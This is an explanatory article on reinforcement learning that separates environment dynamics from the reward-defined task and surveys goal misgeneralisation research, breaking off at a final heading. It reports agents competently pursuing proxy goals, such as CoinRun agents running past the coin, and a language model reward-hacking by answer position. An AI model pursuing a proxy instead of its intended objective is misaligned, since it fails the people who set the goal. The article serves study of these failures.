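# Separating the environment from the task in reinforcement learning: why agents mix them up and how to build agents that transfer to new goals

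## What belongs to the environment and what belongs to the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to maximize its total reward. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs and robot controllers.

A reinforcement learning agent learns both how its surroundings work, such as which doors open or how far a motor turns a wheel, and what earns reward. Ordinary training does not label either kind of knowledge, and an agent can score very well without separating them. This becomes a problem when the agent is given a new goal. A robot that fetches cups has spent a lot of time in the kitchen, but if it retains only habits for reaching cups, it will be little help with plates. Anyone who wants to build an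 agent that accepts new goals, or to judge whether an existing agent does, first has to decide which parts of the problem belong to the environment and which belong to the task.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time runs in steps, and the model has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
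- the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- the reward function $r$, which assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action);
- the discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many versions add a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

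A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ on, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

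A Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function is a controlled Markov process. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, write this process as $E$, for environment, so an MDP is an environment plus a reward. In this basic division, the environment consists of the states, actions and dynamics, and the task is the reward function.

### A corridor of five cells

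An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. It can move left, move right or stay. Pushing against a wall leaves it where it is, and nothing is random. These cells and rules are the whole environment. The task is to be in cell 5, so the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there and 0 for each step elsewhere. The discount is 0.9.

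The best policy is to move right to cell 5 and stay there. The return from cell 5 is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Each cell further left delays the rewards by one step, which multiplies the return by 0.9. From cell 5 down to cell 1, the values are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. In cell 4, the action values are 9 for moving right, 8.1 for staying one step before moving right, and 7.29 for moving left first.

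These numbers depend on the task and the policy as well as the corridor. If the reward moves to cell 1, the list reverses, although the corridor is the same. If the reward stays in cell 5 but the agent follows the policy "always left", cell 5 has a value of 1 and every other cell has a value of 0.

A table with five entries is enough to store these values, but an agent that sees the corridor through a camera needs a neural network. The representation is the set of internal features that the network computes from an observation before it outputs anything. The network's actor chooses actions, and its critic estimates values, which training uses to improve the actor. In many designs, the actor and critic share some layers and hence a representation.

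### Three kinds of transfer

A trained agent can face a new goal in the same environment, the same goal in a new environment, or a new goal in a new environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) writes each situation as a pair of parameters $(c_d, c_r)$, where $c_d$ sets the dynamics and $c_r$ the reward function. The parameters are often hidden, so the agent has to infer them from what happens when it acts. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) had already introduced a model with hidden variables for both, and reported that it adapted within one episode to new rewards and to new combinations of dynamics and reward.

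In the corridor, let $c_d$ be the wiring of the controls, normal or reversed (so that "right" moves the agent left), and let $c_r$ be the rewarded cell. The best action outside the rewarded cell is then:

| | Reward in cell 5 | Reward in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal controls | right | left |
| Reversed controls | left | right |

Reversing the controls while the reward stays in cell 5 leaves all five values unchanged but reverses the best action in every cell, so the old policy is useless. In the bottom right corner, both parameters have changed, and the best action is "right" again, as in the original corridor. An agent that has learned only to press "right" would pass this test perfectly (it loses no reward by pressing into the wall in the rewarded cell), but it would fail both tests that change only one parameter. A test that changes both parameters at once can therefore reveal less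 than a test that changes one.

Separate research fields study these cases. Work on zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent must produce a policy for a new reward without more training, focuses on new goals in a fixed environment. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as a family of MDPs that differ only in $r$. The standard case of an old goal in a new environment comes from robotics, where engineers train a controller in simulation and then run it on a real machine, with the same reward but different physics. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also keeps the reward fixed while gravity or friction varies between contexts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives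 an example where both the goal and the environment change, a self-driving car that must reach new destinations on new road surfaces. The survey also listed variation in the reward function among the settings that still needed benchmarks.

Many of the benchmarks that did exist vary the level, meaning one generated instance of an environment, such as one maze among thousands. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, a seed number determines each level. The usual protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and then tests it on the full range. Kirk and colleagues treat the seed as a "context" that stays fixed during an episode and may affect the reward, the dynamics, the starting state and the agent's view of the state. This definition covers almost any variation, but it doesn't separate the environment from the task. One seed can change both $c_d$ and $c_r$, so a good average score on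 unseen levels doesn't show which of the two changes the agent coped with.

### Two senses of "task"

The literature uses "task" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a task is what the agent should achieve in a given environment. Di Ventura and colleagues use it this way, as does *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016), which gives the example of an office where one agent must reach the kitchen and another the conference room. In the wide sense, a task is a whole problem instance, including the environment. Grigsby and colleagues call the pair $(c_d, c_r)$ a task. In *Explore-Go* (2024), tasks can differ in their reward, dynamics or visuals, and in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a task consists of the agent's starting position, the goal's location and the positions of the doorways. A claim that an agent "generalises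 to new tasks" can therefore mean that it reached new goals or that it reached the same goal in a new environment.

Here "task" has the narrow sense and usually means the reward function, though this is a slight simplification. Abel and colleagues distinguish what a task is from how a designer expresses it to an agent, and treat reward as a way of expressing it. They prove that no ordinary reward function can express some tasks. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If a reward function makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal, then action 2 is optimal in each state, so the policy the designer wanted to exclude is optimal too. This problem does not arise for goals such as "be in cell 5".

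### Where the line is unclear

The end of an episode causes the most practical trouble. The textbook approach is to add an absorbing state, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines as a state that leads only to itself with reward 0. This makes the ending part of the environment, and White objects that it mixes the task with the dynamics. She instead lets the discount depend on the transition. The discount drops to 0 on the move that completes the task, which excludes all later rewards from the return, and the agent moves on to a starting state. The states and dynamics then stay the same whether or not the task has an end.

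An ending can change what the agent should do. With a second, smaller reward in the corridor of 0.2 for each step in cell 1, an agent there can collect 2 by staying forever or 6.761 by leaving at once for cell 5, so it should leave if the interaction never ends. If the episode ends after the first step in cell 5, that cell is worth 1 instead of 10, leaving cell 1 yields about 0.86, and the agent should stay. Even in cell 4, beside the larger reward, it does better to walk to cell 1 (1.458 against 0.9). A workable rule is to ask whether the same ending would occur if the goal changed. A fall down the stairs ends a robot's episode whatever its goal, so that ending belongs to the environment, while an ending that marks success depends on the goal and belongs to the task.

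Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent has only a fixed period to act, the limit is part of the environment, and the agent needs the remaining time as an input; otherwise two states that look identical can require different actions. If the limit exists only to restart training from varied positions, it is not part of the environment, and the learner should include the estimated value of the last state as if the episode had continued. In the corridor, a training episode that stops in cell 5 should give the critic a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. If the critic treats the cut-off as a true ending, it gets a target of 1 instead and averages it with the correct ones.

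Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the correction it learned to hop for at least a million. Hoppers that optimised for a limited time, and could see the clock, learned to throw themselves forward and fall as time ran out. The common programming interface for environments described in *Gymnasium* (2024) accordingly has separate signals for termination, which depends on the state, and truncation, which depends on the clock. Another remedy, from *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), is to run episodes past their nominal length until the missing rewards hardly matter. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, 44 extra steps bring the error below 0.1. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the choice of treatment affects the final policy and that researchers often leave it undocumented, so anyone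 comparing published agents should check which treatment each one received.

Authors also disagree about whether the discount belongs to the task or the environment. White counts it as part of the task, while *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) includes it in the controlled Markov process, on the environment's side. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that discounting is equivalent to random termination. For example, a discount of 0.9 gives the same expected return as no discount and a 10% chance of the episode ending after every step. The discount is a fact about the environment if it represents a risk of breakdown, but part of what the designer wants if it represents impatience. In practice, it is often chosen for neither reason. A thesis, *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal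 Difference Learning* (2020), observes that the discount should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it makes deep reinforcement learning more stable. Lowering it can also change which behavior is best. In the never-ending corridor with the extra 0.2 in cell 1, a discount of 0.5 makes staying in cell 1 worth 0.4 and leaving worth 0.325, so the agent no longer sets out for cell 5. The corridor example treats the discount as part of the environment by keeping it at 0.9 for every goal.

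Starting states are easier to classify. Zheng and colleagues put them with the environment too, and in the corridor the best policy is the same from every cell. But starting states do change the agent's experience. An agent that always starts in cell 4 and soon learns to go right will hardly ever visit cells 1 and 2, so it will have little experience to draw on if the goal later moves there.

Rewards often contain hints as well. Abel and colleagues note, following earlier work, that a reward can both define the task and leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn faster. Careless hints change the task. If the corridor agent gets a bonus of 2 for every move to the right, repeatedly stepping out of cell 5 and back in is worth about 14.7, while staying is worth 10. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')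 - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's value from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. For example, with $\Phi$ equal to the cell number, the value of cell 5 falls from 10 to 5 and that of cell 1 from 6.561 to 5.561. Any other kind of bonus has to count as part of the task, even if the designer meant it only as a hint.

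The hardest case is a visible object that marks the goal. Suppose a flag stands in cell 5. The flag's position can be part of the state, which gives 25 states (five cells for the agent times five for the flag), and the task can be "be where the flag is". Moving the flag to cell 2 then changes the state but not the task. Alternatively, the task can be "be in cell 5", with the flag as decoration, and moving the flag should not affect what the agent does. Both descriptions are legitimate, and the designer can choose either, but the agent does not see that choice. If the flag stands in cell 5 in every training episode, the two reward functions give the same reward at every step, so the agent may learn either one. In the CoinRun experiment, for example, agents trained to collect a coin at the end of each level often ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere.

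## Why the reward does not show the agent which features are the task

Suppose a coin replaces the flag in the corridor, so there are again 25 states, but the coin is in cell 5 in every training episode. The designer wants the agent to reach the coin, so the reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in the coin's cell. Another reward function, "go right", gives 1 for each step in cell 5, wherever the coin is. An agent that starts in cell 3, walks right and stays at the end earns 8.1 under both reward functions. If the coin later moves to cell 1, the same behavior earns 0 under the designer's reward, although an agent that walked left could earn 8.1.

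The rewards the agent received in training fit both goals equally well, even though the designer wrote the reward correctly.

### Identical rewards produce identical agents

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how precisely data can determine a reward function. They call a transition (a state, an action and the next state) reachable if it can occur in an episode that begins in an allowed starting state. Every transition in a training episode is reachable, so if two reward functions agree on all reachable transitions, each training episode has the same return under both, and each policy has the same expected return.

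It follows that no learning algorithm can use reward to tell the two functions apart. If we run the same algorithm twice with the same random numbers, once with each reward function, the first action is the same in both runs because nothing has differed yet. The reward for it is also the same, so the algorithm makes the same update to the network, which then picks the same second action, and so on to the end of training. Both runs end with identical network weights. A larger network or a longer run doesn't help, as long as the reward is the agent's only information about the task.

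With the coin fixed in cell 5, the corridor agent can reach only 5 of the 25 states. "Reach the coin" and "go right" give the same rewards in those five states and different rewards in 8 of the other 20. Even if the reward in each state could only be 0 or 1, more than a million reward functions ($2^{20}$) would fit the training rewards perfectly. Most are bizarre, such as one that rewards the agent for being in cell 5 when the coin is there and for being in cell 2 otherwise.

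Which candidate the agent learns depends on its bias, meaning the patterns that its network and training method pick up most easily. In the corridor, an agent can earn the maximum reward by outputting "right" in every state, since pushing against the wall in cell 5 carries no penalty. Following the coin requires comparing the agent's position with the coin's. An agent biased towards simple rules will therefore learn to go right, even though the reward does not favour that rule.

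Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If the coin is always in cell 5, it doesn't matter which of the two goals the agent has learned. It can matter if the coin moves, because new states become reachable, and in some of them the two goals require different actions.

Training can fail to distinguish two objectives even when their rewards differ at some steps, as long as the same policies are best for both in every training situation. In the corridor, a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.5 in cell 4 gives different returns from "reach the coin", but the best policies are the same. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training may output any capable agent that is optimal for the intended objective in the training situations, it may output one that pursues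 the other objective and does badly where the two diverge.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this failure in trained agents. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. In the paper's terms, the intended objective is the reward used in training, and the behavioral objective is the reward the agent appears to optimise.

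Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently in a new setting. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a change of setting. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails when something changes. Second, there must be a proxy, a different reward that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, because the agent may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal does, or when its reward is given more often.

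The corridor has a proxy but lacks the variety. Nobody could tell from watching whether an agent there seeks cell 5 or just outputs "right" all the time. To separate these cases in general, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent took. Either an agent with some reward function $R$ produced it, or a "device" $d$ did, which is a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it. They average over all candidates of each kind, weighted by prior probabilities $\eta$:

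$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. When a path led straight to the old position of a goal that had moved, the probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

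This works in a small grid, but Langosco and colleagues concede that useful priors are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. For the game experiments, they instead proposed a behavioral objective for each agent and argued that it plausibly explained what the agent did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define what counts as low reward.

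### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game from the Procgen suite. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. For training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and used 100,000 generated levels by default. When they then tested the agent with the coin in a random accessible place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

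Training on 100,000 levels helped the agent cope with unfamiliar layouts, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer either "reach the coin" or "go right", because the two goals coincided in every level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran to the end without the coin far less often, and more randomisation reduced the failure further.

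*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. The agent again learned to run to the end, and it earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. The paper then varied how far from the end the coin could appear in training. Letting it appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level.

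A little variety helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training and compared region sizes from 1 to 16. Larger regions gave better results on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner of a small region still brings the mouse close to the cheese.

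### Yellow gems and red lines

In the other maze experiment, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so its location did not predict the reward. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of the training goal. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

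Later work makes it doubtful that such networks favour colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for the agent in the earlier experiment had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most of the 100 agents they trained there still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

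The proposed explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either channel. In the green channel, a green line looks the same as a yellow one, so an agent that relies on that channel treats the green line as its training goal, while one that relies on the red channel does not. With plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, although only the random seed of the training run differed. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in agents' choices between the gem and the red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of channel, though the rest remains unexplained.

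### Keys, shields and other useful things

Some proxies are things the agent needs to reach the goal. In the keys-and-chests maze of Langosco and colleagues, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every additional key let the agent open another chest. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Half of the keys were useless, and the detour delayed the reward. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

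Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent receives a reward of 1 for eating an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. A shield gives no reward but destroys the next monster that attacks. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always still around, and tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, this agent kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes.

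The agent changed its own situation by defeating the monsters, without anyone moving the goal or redesigning the level. Shields are useful because of how monsters behave, which is a fact about the environment, but the agent trained on short episodes treated collecting them partly as a goal. The training rewards were evidence against that goal, since the agent was rewarded for collecting apples and never for collecting shields. But the mistake had too little effect on the return within 25 steps for training to correct it.

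### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, which shares most of its network with the actor. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The critic had evidently learned to value the end of the level, where the wall stands.

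To test whether the actor had also learned the critic's proxy, they made the end wall permeable. An actor pursuing that proxy would stop at the wall or come back to it. The agent walked through and kept going right every time it reached the wall (n = 114), even though the critic's value estimate in a typical episode peaked just before it.

The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, even though both were trained on the same experience and rewards and shared most of their internal features. No training episode continued past the wall, so the rewards could not reveal the disagreement. The critic's values are therefore not a reliable guide to what the actor will do, and correcting the critic alone may leave the actor pursuing its own proxy.

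### How rare the exceptions can be

The 2022 papers by Langosco and Shah first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. Later work has looked more closely at when agents learn a proxy.

If even one training level separates the proxy from the goal, the two reward functions differ on some reachable transition, and the rewards contain enough information to tell the goal from the proxy. But the difference can be too small to matter in training. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 1% of episodes and in cell 5 in the rest. An agent that starts in cell 3 and always goes right earns 8.019 on average, against a maximum of 8.1. If the coin is in cell 1 in 10% of episodes, the same agent earns 7.29.

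*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a theorem. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the proxy can leave the agent more than $C$ short of the best return. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy achieves the best return. Suppose also that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls short by at most 1 on the exceptional levels, so it falls short by at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at that policy. If the share of exceptional levels then rises to $\beta$ in deployment, such a policy can fall short of the best average return by more than $\beta C$. The theorem doesn't account for the learner's biases, so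 it shows that the failure is possible but doesn't predict it.

They trained agents in three kinds of grid maze, with exceptional levels making up either none of the training levels or between 0.001% and 10% of them. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the one with keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the exceptional levels separated the two, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun but had not tried smaller shares. Evidently no safe percentage carries over from one environment to another, though training methods that select the levels where the agent does worst can lower the share required.

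### Goals left over from earlier training

What an agent learned before also influences which features it treats as the task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and then retrained most of them on another object. They tested each with 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

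Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing between two such objects, but their choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score, and in about 90% of the pairs they had held out, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested. After agents were retrained on a new object, features of the first object kept some of their value. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value and the agent learned less about the new object.

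Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a fixed level. If that level is 8, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 4 each. If the goal then changes to a black cross, the new object already has a value of 4 from its shape, so training adds 2 to each of its features. "Cross" rises to 6 and "black" to 2. The black cross is now worth 8, but the red cross is worth 10. This agent would reach every black cross in its new training mazes and still prefer a red one if both were present.

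Some features were easier for the real agents than others, so Brown and Young fitted the model's parameters to data. After fitting it only to agents trained on one object, they could predict the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, which suggests that order matters less than the example implies. They trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown how much the seed can affect results, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any single agent. Still, retraining an agent on a new goal may not remove the old one.

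The same kind of failure appears outside mazes. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions biased so that the right answer was A. The reward was correct for every question in that set, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

### Is this just distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later receives, and it causes failures throughout machine learning. Shah and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow, because all its training photographs of wolves had snow in them. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent made the same mistake and that the new name adds nothing.

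The sceptic is right about the cause. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as a failure to generalise beyond the training distribution, and Shah and colleagues call it a strict subset of such failures. But both groups reply that an agent can fail because it lacks skill or because it pursues the wrong goal, and that these failures have different consequences. When a classifier gives a wrong label, it is hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. Langosco and colleagues argue that the two can be told apart in reinforcement learning, because capability roughly corresponds to understanding the dynamics, and the goal to understanding the reward function. This is the same distinction as the one between the environment and the task.

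Shah and colleagues studied an agent that failed in two ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at first, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. It could observe the rewards it had just received, so in principle it could have noticed that following the partner was a mistake.

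The distinction is harder to draw in a simple environment. In the corridor with reversed controls, the agent that always outputs "right" walks to cell 1 and stays there. An observer might conclude that it competently seeks cell 1, when in fact it has failed to adapt to the new dynamics. A maze makes this confusion less likely, because repeating one action seldom leads anywhere. Shah and colleagues tighten the definition by counting only agents that could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, either immediately or after a little tuning. Even then, the goal we attribute to an agent is a hypothesis. The CoinRun agent's behavior fitted both "go right" and "go to the wall" until the researchers let it walk through the wall.

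## How learning values ties features of the environment to one task

Even an agent that has learned the intended goal can be hard to retrain for a new one. It stores its knowledge of the environment in the networks that compute its values and actions, and training shaped those networks for a single reward function.

### One number for distance and reward

With the reward in cell 5 of the corridor, cell 3 has a value of 8.1, which is the reward of 10 times a discount of 0.81 for being two steps away. The distance is a fact about the environment and the reward is the task, but the value contains only the product of the two numbers.

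Other rewards give cell 3 the same value. If the agent earned 0.81 per step for staying in cell 3, the value would be $0.81/(1-0.9) = 8.1$. It would also be 8.1 if the reward of 1 moved to cell 1, which is also two steps away. The best action is "right" in the original case, "stay" in the second and "left" in the third, so the agent can't determine the best action from this value alone.

Someone who knows the rules of the corridor and the agent's policy can use the full table of five values to recover the reward in each cell. Subtracting 0.9 times the next cell's value from the cell's own value gives $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$ in cell 3 and $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ in cell 5. But an agent that learns only values and actions has no separate record of the rules, so it can't do this calculation. When the reward changes, it has to relearn its values from experience.

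The critic's old values can even slow the actor's learning of a new goal. An actor learns from the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Suppose the reward moves to cell 1 while the critic still has its old values, including 8.1 for cell 3. A step left from cell 3 earns no reward and leads to a cell valued at 7.29, so its estimated advantage is $0.9 \times 7.29 - 8.1 = -1.54$. A step right leads to a cell valued at 9, so its estimated advantage is $0.9 \times 9 - 8.1 = 0$. Until the critic's values change, training pushes the actor away from the new goal.

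### Features that only another goal would need

Training a network on one reward does nothing to preserve features needed only for another. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a representation optimal for an actor or a critic if it sorts observations into as few internal states as possible while still allowing the best possible performance in that role.

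When the corridor's reward is in cell 3, the actor has to go right in cells 1 and 2, stay in cell 3, and go left in cells 4 and 5, so it needs three internal states. The critic also needs three, but it groups the cells differently. Cells 2 and 4 are both worth 9 and cells 1 and 5 are both worth 8.1, so it can merge each pair without error. An actor that received only the critic's states could not tell whether to go left or right. If the goal then moved to cell 5, the critic's features would be the same there as in cell 1, at the opposite end of the corridor.

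Garcin and colleagues use the example of an agent that checks parts on an assembly line. Levels differ in what the parts should look like, how many there are and in what order they come. The agent accepts or rejects one part at a time and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The optimal actor representation has two states, "accept" and "reject". It can discard the part's shape, the number of parts left and everything about the next part. If the factory later wanted the good parts sorted by shape, a representation that had discarded shape would not help.

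The critic needs the number of parts left. If each correct decision earns 1 and the discount is 0.9, the best achievable value is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three, whether or not the current part is defective. An actor given only this number could do no better than reject every part, which keeps the episode going. Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared representation is generally not optimal for both the actor and the critic.

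Real networks can retain more information than the smallest possible representation would. In the experiments by Garcin and colleagues, an actor with its own network kept about 90% of the information about value in its observations, although nobody had trained it to predict values. So a feature that the current task doesn't need may survive training, but a designer can't rely on that.

### Details that identify the level

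Actors and critics often share a representation because sharing saves computation and can improve the features, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing also makes agents overfit, because predicting values requires more information than choosing actions.

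Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. In both levels, the best first action is to move right. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. With the discount of 0.999 used in training, the value of the opening position is therefore about 9.8 in the black level and 9.5 in the blue one.

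The opening layout of a level doesn't indicate its length. To predict the correct values for two levels of different lengths, the critic has to recognise each level, for example by its background. If the actor and critic share a representation, the actor also receives these background features and may base its actions on them. In a new level, the background doesn't help predict the length or choose an action.

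Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen levels but predicted values less accurately. This is weak evidence for the argument, since a larger set of levels is harder to memorise whether or not the actor and critic share features.

Giving the policy and the value function separate networks is the obvious remedy, but it removes the shared features that Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) reported were critical in Procgen in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. Raileanu and Fergus noted that agents with fully separate networks made no visible progress in many of the games. Their explanation was that learning to predict values gives the network a denser and less noisy training signal than learning to act, and that an actor learning from images needs this signal to form useful features.

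Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC) gives the critic its own network and trains the actor's network to predict advantages instead of values, as well as to choose actions. An advantage compares an action with the agent's usual behavior from the same position, so it should depend less on how much of the level remains. IDAAC also trains a discriminator, an extra network that uses the actor's features from two moments in an episode to predict which came first. The actor's network learns to make this prediction impossible, which discourages features that track progress through a level.

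After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, IDAAC set a record with an average score of 163.7 on unseen levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), an earlier method by Cobbe and colleagues, scored 152.2, although it did better on the training levels (144.5 against IDAAC's 132.2). Without the discriminator, Raileanu and Fergus's method scored 162.3. The standard deviation across runs was about 6, so the discriminator's contribution is hard to distinguish from noise. Test scores were lower when the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledged that they had no firm theoretical argument for why advantages work better.

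A separate critic can't remove the actor's own incentive to memorise levels. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) proves that when training reuses a limited set of levels, a policy that recognises each level can earn more reward on them than one that relies only on the general rules of the game. For instance, it can take a running jump because it has learned that the landing spot on that level is safe. The paper's standard agent, trained on 500 CoinRun levels, averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones, while an agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.05 on new ones.

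### What changes when the actor and critic separate

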